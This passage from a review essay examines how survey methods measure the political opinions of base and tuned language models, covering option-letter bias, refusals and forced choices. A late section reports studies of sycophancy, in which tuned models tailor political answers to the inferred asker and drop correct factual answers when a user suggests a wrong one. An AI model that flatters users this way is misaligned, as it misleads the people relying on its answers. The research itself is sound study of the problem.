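The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models doubled them. The correlations show how well each model ranked the 15 pairs from most alike to most different. Base models ranked them better in two cases, but the two 32B models did about equally well. Because the pairs all come from the same six groups, these correlations are less precise than correlations from 15 independent observations would be.

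Narrow answers could produce the doubling without any change in what the model has learned about the groups. In the example with 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, replacing each party's majority with unanimity made the difference five times as large. By one measure of shared word pairs, the tuned models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, even though the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The prompt's wording, "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", may have made the replies more alike, because it sounds like a request for a typical Democrat's answer rather than a random Democrat's.

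The base models' smaller differences between groups could have an equally simple cause. If 30% of their replies ignored the stated group and followed the same pattern for everyone, every difference would shrink to 70% of its original size. This is plausible because a base model learned the group only from an earlier line of the transcript, such as "I am a Democrat." The true shrinkage may be larger than it appears, because chance inflates the measured differences. With about 80 usable replies per question, two groups would appear to differ by roughly 0.1 even if the model treated them identically.

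### Answering as a respondent or estimating a population

Grief-Albert and colleagues think that studies of simulated surveys disagree partly because they confuse two tasks. In what Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation, the model answers as a single respondent many times and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of a population would choose each option. A tuned model might be bad at emulation and good at estimation, just as a pollster can know how a country's opinions divide without being able to answer as each voter would.

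They gave both tasks to the same six models, and the estimation task to Claude Opus 4.6 as well. The table shows the average error across the general public and the six groups, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | Answering: total variation | Answering: Wasserstein | Estimating: total variation | Estimating: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
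| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even spread | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

When answering as respondents, the base models had lower errors than their tuned versions for every population and on both measures, but that does not make them good respondents. On total variation, they had higher errors than an even spread of answers in 10 of 21 comparisons (three base models for each of seven populations). On Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors, they had higher errors in only one.

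On total variation, all three base models beat the even spread for Democrats and very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. The base models' errors were similar for all the groups, between 0.22 and 0.30, but the even spread was a much better guess for the conservative groups because their answers to these economic questions were more evenly divided. A study of liberals alone would therefore have made the base models look considerably better.

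The tuned models were generally more accurate than the base models on the estimation task. The tuned Olmo 3 32B had a total variation of 0.427 when it answered as respondents and 0.185 when it estimated their answers. The two 7B models were exceptions, as they were about equally accurate and neither did better than an even spread. At least the larger models therefore retain information about how opinion divides after tuning, even though their own answers don't reflect it. It is less clear whether tuning adds to this information. The base models had to continue an unfinished list of percentages, and the tuned models may have done better simply because they were better at following the request.

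GPT-4o showed the same contrast on 100 Pew questions with five-point scales. When Jang and colleagues had it answer as 100 personas and added up the answers, the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46. When they asked it for the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. Copying the personas' demographic details from actual Pew respondents didn't help. Even on the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, they were more accurate than the personas' answers (0.34 against 0.49).

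Estimates can also have too much spread. In a smaller test, Ziaei had GPT-4o estimate how people matching each persona would answer, then drew one answer at random from each estimate. The spread ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34. On the question about wife-beating, it rose from 0 to 1.02, nearly matching the spread of real answers, but on the importance of family, the simulated answers varied twice as much as real ones.

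Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, covered many more subjects, with 20 datasets of human answers and 13 matched pairs of base and tuned models. They took the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters but had the tuned models state percentages. In effect, they compared base models answering the questions with tuned models estimating how people would answer. Tuning helped most where people largely agree, by up to 40 points on the study's scale. The benefit shrank as human disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the most divided questions.

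The scoring method produces part of this pattern. A model's score is 100 × (1 − its error/the average error of an even spread on that dataset), where error is the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers. Suppose that average is 0.25. On a question where people split 50/50, an even spread has no error and scores 100. Where they split 95/5, its error is 0.45 and it scores −80. A base model with nearly even answers would therefore score well on divided questions and badly on lopsided ones, even if its answers carried no information about public opinion.

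## How much of the shift comes from answer order and option letters?

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue that models choose survey options largely because of their letter or position in the list. After correcting for this, they find that most models' answers are close to evenly spread across the options. Such models will seem to match whichever group is most evenly divided, so the researchers suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans could be an artefact. Their account explains well which groups base models match, but it explains much less of the change between OpenAI's base and tuned models.

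### Option letters in a census questionnaire

The critique uses the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The researchers gave 43 models 25 of its multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and included base models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 and tuned ones such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. Like Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers took each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. They then compared these with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

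They then asked each question again with the answers in every possible order, leaving the letters where they were. "Yes" is option A in one prompt and option B in another. (For questions with more than six options they used at most 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at most 50, because of the cost.) They define option-letter bias as

bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the model's average probability for the letter A over all the orders, and k is the number of options. Each answer appears under "A" equally often, so a model that responds only to the content has a bias of 0. With two options, a model that always picks "A" has a bias of 0.5 and one that never does has a bias of −0.5.

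The paper illustrates this with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months:

| Order of the options | P("A") | P("B") | Share for "yes" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% |
| A. No, B. Yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% |

When asked whether the person has given birth, the model gives a high probability to "yes" in one order and to "no" in the other. Its average probability for "A" after rescaling is 0.86, so its bias is 0.36. Its order-adjusted answer, the average share for "yes" over the two orders, is 52%. In the census, most people answer "no".

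All the models had a substantial bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Tuned models were about as biased as base models.

In a further test on base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters separately from the positions. Letter bias was more common than position bias, and position bias fell more as models got larger. They suspected that models favour "A" because many English sentences start with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I" instead. Labels such as "R", "S" and "N" made letter bias somewhat less common but increased position bias, so changing the labels is a poor remedy. Averaging over all orders corrects for both biases, because each answer appears equally often under each letter and in each position.

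### After averaging over the orders

After this adjustment, the base models' answers were almost perfectly even across the options on every question, regardless of model size. Small base models had looked much more certain than large ones before it, mostly because they favored a particular letter. GPT-2's answers, for example, could imply a population with far too many men or far too many women, depending on which option came first.

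The adjusted answers of tuned models varied more from question to question, so these models were responding more to the content. But their answers were still generally spread more evenly across the options than the census answers. Tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only among the largest models, those with around 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the census, but they were closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

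Despite this last result, GPT-4 may still have been a better guide to the census than an even spread on the other 19 questions. Suppose 90% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 65%. The model's answer is closer to 50/50 than to 90/10, yet it is a better estimate of the census than 50/50 would be. A model can therefore fail this test on most questions even if its answers reflect something about the population.

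Another objection is that census questions are about facts of a particular person's life, and the model isn't asked about any real person. An even split is a sensible answer to a question about an unknown person's sex. It is less sensible for the question about giving birth, but the model isn't prompted to estimate national rates. Opinion questions might be different.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues address this in two ways. They repeated the analysis on the Pew questions used by Santurkar and colleagues and the international questions used by Durmus and colleagues. The answers from every model they tested were again closer to an even spread than to those of any human group. They also had models fill in the whole census form, with their earlier answers included in the prompt, so that by the later questions the form described a particular person. A trained classifier could still tell the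 models' forms from real ones more than 90% of the time, with or without the order adjustment. The test is strict, because one odd combination of answers can reveal that a model filled in the form, but the result suggests that the lack of a particular person in the prompt was not the main problem.

### Why even answers seem to favour some groups

If a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, its group match scores depend mostly on how the groups themselves answered. For example, on a question with four ordered options, group X might answer 10/20/30/40 percent and group Y 50/30/15/5, so X is more evenly divided. The table shows how closely several hypothetical models match each group.

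| Imaginary model | Answers (%) | Score with X | Score with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with an even spread | 25/25/25/25 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Tuned model, survey order only | 99/1/0/0 | 0.337 | 0.753 |
| Tuned model that only picks "A", averaged with the reversed order | 49.5/0.5/0.5/49.5 | 0.770 | 0.750 |
| Tuned model that only picks "A", averaged over all 24 orders | 25/25/25/25 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

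Suppose a base model seems to favor answer X, although it has no view, and the tuned model seems to favor Y, which is listed first as option A. Researchers can test whether this shift is real by reversing the order of the answers. If the tuned model chose Y for its content, it will choose Y again, and the shift is real. If it was mainly picking "A", it will switch to X. Averaging the results from the two orders can then put X back in front, and the apparent change of opinion disappears.

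Reversing the list is enough to show that the model tends to pick a particular letter, but combining the two orders makes it appear split between the two extremes. Only the full set of orders spreads its answers evenly across the options. But of the 24 ways to arrange four options, only two keep a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all" in sequence. The scrambled scales are unlike anything the human respondents saw, and their confusing order might make a model's answers more even than they would otherwise be.

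The Pew data fit this account closely. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these are the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers are closest to an even spread. The models poorly represented people aged 65 and over and widowed people, who have the least even answers among the age and marital groups. Evenness can therefore explain the match with poorer Americans without assuming that base models learned their views from training text.

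The same relationship held for whole countries. This supports the simpler explanation that Llama 2 and Mistral matched Nigerians better than Americans before tuning because Nigerians' answers were probably more evenly spread.

### The shift in OpenAI's models

The critics are more tentative about tuning. They say that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups "could be an artifact of systematic biases", but they did not test this on the models that showed the shift. They gave OpenAI's models the census questions but not the opinion surveys, because of the cost.

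Santurkar and colleagues had already shuffled the options as a check, and the party gap in OpenAI's models grew when they did. They used one random order for each question, the same for every model, so this was not the same as order adjustment. It was still a good test of whether a habit of picking certain letters caused the shift, because shuffling breaks the link between the letter "A" and any particular end of the scale.

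In the example, a model that always picks "A" scores 0.417 higher with group Y than with group X when the options are in the survey's order. With random orders, it averages 0.583 with X and 0.575 with Y, so Y's lead disappears. If text-davinci-003's liberal lean had come from a preference for a letter, shuffling the options should have removed most of it.

The next table shows how much the gap between two groups' scores changed from davinci to text-davinci-003. A positive number means a shift towards the first group.

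| Gap | Survey order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus very conservative | +0.058 | +0.079 |
| Postgraduate minus less than high school | +0.058 | +0.065 |
| Income $100,000 or more minus under $30,000 | +0.040 | +0.039 |

The shifts are at least as large when the options are shuffled as when they are in the survey's order. A tendency to choose certain option letters therefore seems to explain almost none of the shift in these two models.

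The political shift is probably real, at least for davinci and text-davinci-003, although shuffling the options does not rule out every artefact. Whatever the order, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option matches groups that favour the ends of the scale less well. If the very conservative choose extreme answers more often than liberals do, this alone could make the model match liberals better. But the same effect should also reduce its match with the very liberal. In the shuffled data, text-davinci-003 matched the very liberal much better than the very conservative (0.703 against 0.639), while davinci had matched the very liberal slightly worse than the very conservative.

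The education and income results are harder to judge. The reversal on income may come partly from tuning making the model's answers less evenly spread across the options, because the critics found that the answers of people on low incomes are the most evenly spread of any income group.

### Three models that did not fit

The critics' rule also had exceptions in the opinion surveys. Before adjusting for answer order, the Pew scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and the two tuned Llama 3 models did not depend on how evenly each group answered. These three models had used the most pretraining computation of those compared. After the adjustment, their scores followed the same pattern as those of their base models and all the others.

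Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take this as a sign that the three models' apparent preferences came from answer order and option letters. They may be right, but a modest lean could go unnoticed within a shared trend. Their analysis shows how scores rise with the evenness of a group's answers. It does not report whether liberals, for example, scored a few hundredths above the trend after tuning, and the shift in OpenAI's models was only about that large.

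Adjusting for order does not erase a genuine preference either. Suppose a tuned model chooses the first option for its content 30% of the time and otherwise picks whichever option is labelled "A". Averaged over all 24 orders, its answers split 47.5/17.5/17.5/17.5. It scores 0.683 with X and 0.900 with Y, so it still clearly favours Y, even though it chose most of its answers by letter.

Several of the shifts described earlier do not depend on one order of lettered options. Faulborn and colleagues mostly used free text, which has no option letters, and Song and colleagues averaged over both directions of the rating scale. But the apparent shift of AI21's models towards Democrats did not hold up when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options. A researcher who has tested only one order can't tell whether a shift depends on that order.

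### Order effects in Llama 2 before and after tuning

How much answer order affects the comparison between base and tuned models depends partly on whether tuning changes a model's sensitivity to order. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). They took opinion questions from the Pew surveys and changed each in a way known to affect human answers. They reversed the order of the options in 271 questions, and in 40 others they asked whether something should be forbidden instead of whether it should be allowed. They sampled 50 answers to each version from the base models and from the tuned chat models.

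The table gives the average change in points. For reversed options, it shows only the size of the change, because the paper's definition doesn't make clear which end of the list a positive number refers to. For "forbid", the number is the share answering "no" to allowing something minus the share answering "yes" to forbidding it.

| Llama 2 size | Reversed options: base | Reversed options: chat | "Forbid" wording: base | "Forbid" wording: chat |
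|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 24.9 | 9.8 | −60.4 | −7.1 |
| 13B | 45.8 | 9.3 | −55.1 | −7.3 |
| 70B | 5.1 | 0.5 | −42.2 | +4.0 |

Reversing the options had a smaller effect on the chat model at every size, and no detectable effect on the largest one.

The wording results support the same conclusion. "A. Yes" was the first option in both versions of each question, so a model that always chose it would score −100. The base models scored about −50, which suggests that they often answered "A. Yes" to opposite questions. None of the chat models' scores differed detectably from zero. There were only 40 of these questions, and not every pair was an exact opposite, but the difference between base and chat models is very large.

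This seems to conflict with the finding that tuned models had as much letter bias as base models, but the measurements differ. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from many families on factual questions and read the letters' probabilities directly. Tjuatja and colleagues compared versions of one family on opinion questions, told each model to answer with a letter, and sampled until they got one. Tuning may well reduce order effects for some models and prompts but not others.

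For Llama 2, at least, the base model's answers are less reliable than the tuned model's. If tuning weakens the base model's preference for a particular answer position, a study that uses only the survey's order could report this as a change of opinion. The error can go in either political direction. For example, if the favoured position held the liberal answer, tuning would seem to move the model to the right.

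Tuning made Llama 2 less robust in some respects. The chat models reacted more strongly than the base models to typos and scrambled letters, which people can usually ignore. Where these changes significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat model in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average. The chat models also changed their answers more in the "odd/even" test, which added or removed a middle option. Shuffling the options therefore addresses only one of the ways a question's form can affect a tuned model's answers.

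### Newer models

More recent work confirms that order matters, although most of it tests only tuned models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models built on Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a small tuned model, answer as members of different demographic groups. Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point question, that is more than half the distance from one option to the next. Order effects in people are usually smaller. The shift in the models' answers was similar whether the researchers set the group with a persona prompt or further training, so they attribute it to the underlying model.

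Larger models seem to be less sensitive to option order. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, varying the option order, the language, the instructions and other features of the prompt. Option order had a statistically significant effect in all seven models above one billion parameters, but in early analyses it mattered less than the language or the wording of the instructions. Changing the language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the test's scale from −10 to 10.

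Further training can also reduce a model's preference for a letter, and a small number of examples may be enough. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2 chose option C too often on US bar exam questions, and Llama 3 favoured C and D. Both preferences weakened as the researchers fine-tuned the models on more examples, and Llama 2 was close to balanced after 75 to 125. The result may not carry over to opinions, because bar exam questions have correct answers that a model can learn to choose regardless of their letter. Since the favoured letters here were C and D, a check that looks only for a preference for "A" could miss the problem.

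*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on the distributions of people's survey answers, then shuffled the options in the test questions. The model's scores fell by 0.02 to 0.08, for example from 0.777 to 0.753. The researchers consider this small next to the benefit of the training. But some of the drops are as large as the differences between demographic groups in the Pew comparison, so they would matter in a study of whose opinions the model matches.

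Preference tuning might add an order effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even strong reward models can favour an answer for its position in a list, and argues that a reward model could pass this bias on to the language model it is used to train. This is plausible, but finding the bias in reward models does not establish that language models acquire it from them.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reversed the scale for both base and tuned models by keeping the numbers in place and swapping the labels. But its base models gave many invalid answers, some of which listed several options without choosing one, and averaging over the two orders can't correct for these. The share of discarded answers may also differ between the orders.

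Survey software for language models now includes such checks. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that can automatically shuffle or reverse the options and replace letters with numbers or other labels. It can also shuffle the questions, whose order is a separate problem that adjusting for option order doesn't solve. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the effect of a model's earlier answers on its later ones can differ between post-training releases. A base model and its tuned version may therefore respond differently to their own earlier answers when they fill in a whole questionnaire. Asking each question in a fresh prompt, as Santurkar and colleagues did in their main comparison, avoids this.

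### Random answers that look moderate

Correcting for answer order can make a model look centrist when it is actually ignoring the statements. The Political Compass test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Debevc and colleagues worked out its scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look authoritarian. When the researchers average over four arrangements of the options and their labels, the same model scores zero on both axes and looks centrist.

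To tell a moderate model from a random one, Debevc and colleagues used its individual answers to calculate how often it chose one of the two "strongly" options and how often it pointed towards the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most tuned models. A model whose answers don't depend on the statements will point that way half the time, for a score of 0.50.

| Model | "Strongly" options, economic statements | Towards the left, economic | Towards the libertarian side, social |
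|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to answer as a centrist | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The smallest model's overall score was near the centre, but its answers were not moderate. It chose a "strongly" option on 79% of the economic statements, and these answers pointed left and right equally often. The 27B model's answers did look moderate when the researchers told it to be a centrist. It mostly chose the milder options, while the direction of its answers changed little.

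The larger models had a more consistent lean, and the Qwen models followed the same trend. This may be just because larger models are better at responding to the statements, which makes a lean easier to detect, and not because they hold stronger political views.

Debevc and colleagues tested no base models, but their warning applies to the base models that scored near the centre in the studies by Rozado and by Faulborn and colleagues. If those central scores came from noise, tuning made the models answer consistently enough for a lean to be measured, rather than changing their views from centrist to liberal.

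## Do forced choices show opinions that free answers do not?

Shuffling the options doesn't help when the answer a model would give isn't among them. If the prompt allows it, a tuned model often declines to take a side or sets out the arguments for both. A base model may continue the text without answering. When researchers count only the option letters, or tell the model it must pick one, they record an opinion for either kind of model. For several tuned models, that opinion differs from what they write when they can answer more freely. But researchers who score written text also find differences between base and tuned models, so the forced-choice format can't explain the whole shift.

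### Refusals that the option letters miss

Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% among tuned models, although developers train them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. The researchers calculated each rate by dividing the probability of the letter for "Refused" by the total probability of all the option letters.

Suppose a tuned model gives 90% of its probability to "As", the start of a reply like "As an AI, I don't have opinions". It gives 9.8% to the letters of the other answers and 0.2% to the letter for "Refused". A researcher who counts only the letters gets a refusal rate of 0.2/10, or 2%, although the model would decline nine times out of ten. The researcher calculates the model's opinions from the 9.8%. A base model could put just as little probability on the letters for a different reason, such as starting a new question instead of answering.

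The example is more extreme than the average in the Pew comparison, where tuned models put more probability on the answer letters than base models did. OpenAI's models of that time may have refused very little, but the example is fairly accurate for some later models.

### Does the first letter match the written answer?

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave 414 of the Pew questions to six tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They recorded which option letter was most likely at the start of each reply, then let the model write the full reply. A classifier that was 99% accurate on test data matched each full reply to an option or marked it as a refusal. The researchers asked each question in ten option orders and tried four instructions, some of which required a single-letter answer.

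For Llama 2 7B, the most probable answer letter disagreed with the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. The figure was 13.3% for the 70B version, and Mistral's models generally had fewer mismatches than Llama's. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, and the 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the time. But many mismatches remained among the questions the models did answer. If a model is going to start its reply with "Sure", the probabilities of the letters as the first word describe a reply it is unlikely to give.

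An example of the answer format can bias which letter a model chooses. When the prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt asked for a letter without an example. Its written answers were more evenly distributed.

In five of the six models, the written answers also varied less with the order of the options. This result is partly misleading, because a model that refuses in every order counts as perfectly consistent, and Llama 2 7B refused often. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is more convincing because it uses questions on school and university subjects, where refusals are less common. It measures the entropy of each model's answers over several option orders, with lower entropy meaning more consistent answers.

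| Tuned model | Letter and text disagree | Entropy of first-letter answers | Entropy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were clearly more stable in the three models with frequent mismatches. In the two with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers also favored particular letters less than the first-letter answers did, even after a statistical correction for that preference in the first-letter answers. Some of the order effects found in tuned models may therefore come from reading the letter probabilities instead of the reply. But knowledge questions have correct answers, which probably makes written replies to them more stable than written replies to opinion questions.

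Neither study included base models. A base model has no usual style of reply, so the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters may reflect its opinions at least as well as its text does. If so, using letter probabilities to compare a base model with its tuned version misrepresents the tuned version more, even though both are measured the same way.

### When models don't have to choose

The Political Compass test has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that in 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test on language models, researchers had told the models to pick an answer. They then gave the test's 62 statements and four options to ten tuned models without telling them to choose.

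Both versions of GPT-4, the older of two GPT-3.5 versions and Zephyr never picked an option. The newer GPT-3.5 picked one once. Llama 2 7B picked one for 6.5% of the statements and Llama 2 13B for 45.2%. An early Mistral 7B picked one most often, for 75.8%.

The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95 of them, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion. But only 6 were outright refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Most of these replies therefore contained arguments that a multiple-choice score can't record, and some leaned one way despite the disclaimer.

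Adding instructions such as "You have to pick one of the four options" changed the results for some models. The GPT-3.5 models then gave a valid answer at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models still gave almost none. Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The prompt therefore partly determines which models get a political score.

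Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, researchers can't infer its political views from the side it picks. This seems too strong to me as a general rule, since pollsters also press undecided people, and users do sometimes demand a one-word answer. A forced choice is reasonable evidence of what a model does when pressed to choose, but poor evidence of what it would write to someone who asked for its thoughts on taxes.

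### Multiple choice against written opinions

Röttger and colleagues also had the early Mistral 7B and the newer GPT-3.5 write about each statement, for example in a blog post. They still told the models to take a clear stance but gave them no options to choose from. They used ten versions of the prompt in each format, and GPT-4 labelled the texts.

GPT-3.5 changed sides on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. Each time, the model mostly agreed with the statement in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in its free answers. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall effect as a move towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. On the economic axis, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right. On the social axis, 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69.2% of Mistral's went from authoritarian to libertarian.

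A habit of disagreeing in writing, or of agreeing in multiple choice, could produce much of this. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 25 of the test's social statements as right-wing and 10 as left-wing. If "right-wing" here means authoritarian, a model that switched from agreeing to disagreeing with randomly chosen social statements would move in the libertarian direction 71% of the time, close to Mistral's figure. On the economic axis, a left-leaning model starts out agreeing with more left-wing statements, so switching to disagreement would tend to move it right. These results therefore show that the format matters a great deal, but they are weak evidence that free writing reveals different political views.

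*Whose Side Are You On?* compared the formats on a newer model, the tuned Gemma 3 12B. For each politician's post, the model answered five multiple-choice prompts, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment to go with a quotation of the post. The researchers kept the 1,460 of 2,000 cases in which at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The model took the same stance in all three formats in only 714 of these cases (48.9%).

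Many of the disagreements were not reversals. Two annotators examined 30 of them, each with three answers, and found 22 answers that took a side only weakly or with qualifications. Another ten addressed a minor point in the post instead of its main claim. Five were refusals, all in multiple-choice answers, so a fixed list of options doesn't always prevent refusals, at least when it includes "neutral" and "not sure". The judge model that labelled the written texts mislabelled three answers in this sample, but it was wrong on 11 of 70 in a separate check, so its errors may account for more of the disagreement than this sample suggests.

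### Why incoherent answers look centrist

In Rozado's political orientation tests, base models gave unusable responses 42% of the time, compared with 11% for tuned models. The tuned models' unusable responses were often refusals, especially from GPT-4, whose rate of unusable responses was 33%. Rozado repeated a question up to ten times until the model gave a usable answer, so the final scores leave out the refusals and the most obvious nonsense.

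Rozado labelled a sample of responses by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones 93% of the time for tuned models but only 56% for base models. Many of the responses counted in the base models' scores may therefore not have answered the question.

Random answers pull a score towards the centre because they are as likely to point left as right. If a share r of a model's answers is random, and random answers average 0, then

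measured score = (1 − r) × average score of the other answers.

Suppose that a base model and its tuned version both average −4 on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right) when they respond to the question. Random answers average 0, so if 60% of the base model's answers are random, it scores −1.6. If 10% of the tuned model's answers are random, it scores −3.6. Tuning would seem to have moved the model two points to the left, although the answers that respond to the question lean as far left as before. Repeating the test many times doesn't help, because the base model's average settles at −1.6 rather than −4.

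Rozado accepts that a lean learned in pretraining might become visible only after tuning, even if the tuning were politically neutral, but the example doesn't show that base models have a hidden left-wing lean.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Most surveys of language models don't tell the model who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this information changes the answers by adding one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They gave six tuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

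| Stated asker | Closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The average shift for the Republican asker was about eight times the shift for the Democratic one, measured by distance from the two parties' answers. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat the default asker as someone who wants a liberal answer. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. With no stated asker, 75% of the models' replies named the option that Democrats favour, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

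One objection is that a model could read the added sentence as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). They would expect a model with firm views to resist. I don't find this persuasive. If every model gave conservative answers on request, they would all end up in roughly the same place, and those that started furthest left would move the most. The correlation is also based on only six models.

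The test with less political askers is more informative. On the same 30 questions, the models' distance from Democrats' answers changed by 0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. It changed by 0.035 for an "ordinary American", 0.032 for a retiree and practically nothing for a student with civics homework. So the left lean is not just a response to academics. It would probably also appear for most users who don't mention their politics, but it could disappear or reverse for those who do.

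Törnberg and Schimmel tested no base models, so their results don't show whether tuning made the answers depend more on the asker. A study of factual questions suggests that it might have. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when a user states a wrong answer. At least one wrong suggestion changed the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's answer on 32.8% of the questions it otherwise reliably got right.

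The researchers traced the effect to attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another:

1. They ran the model on a question with the user's wrong opinion and again without it.
2. They repeated the run with the opinion but replaced one head's output with its output from the run without it.
3. They measured how far this restored the model's original preference for the correct answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

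Seven of the ten attention heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion were the same in the base and tuned models, so tuning did not create this mechanism. But the tuned model's ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both models.

Picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model exaggerates the difference. A line fitted to all the heads in the earlier layers has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase closer to a third than a doubling. The study also compared only one matched pair of models, and only the tuned one used a chat template. If the result carries over to political questions, a survey that doesn't say who is asking would miss one of the things that tuning changes.

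### Does a tuned model have one stance to measure?

Small changes in wording can also change a tuned model's score. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral how it "perceives" a statement instead of for its "perspective", its economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across ten such wordings, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23.

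Rozado objects to comparing the models to a spinning arrow, because their answers keep leaning in much the same political direction. When Rozado gave each model the same test ten times, with varying instructions, the standard deviation was typically 6.7% of the average score for tuned models and 18.3% for base models. Even in the study by Röttger and colleagues, both models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under every wording.

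Both sides have a point, because an average over dozens of statements can lean reliably to one side even when a third of the individual answers depend on the wording. A researcher can reasonably say that a tuned model leans left on a given test when the prompt doesn't mention who is asking. One answer to one prompt is much weaker evidence that the model supports or opposes a particular policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, which seems right for comparisons with base models too.

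### Do written answers also change after tuning?

The leftward shift after tuning also appears when models write their answers instead of choosing option letters. In the written answers that Potter and colleagues, Rozado, and Faulborn and colleagues scored, tuned models generally leaned further left than base models.

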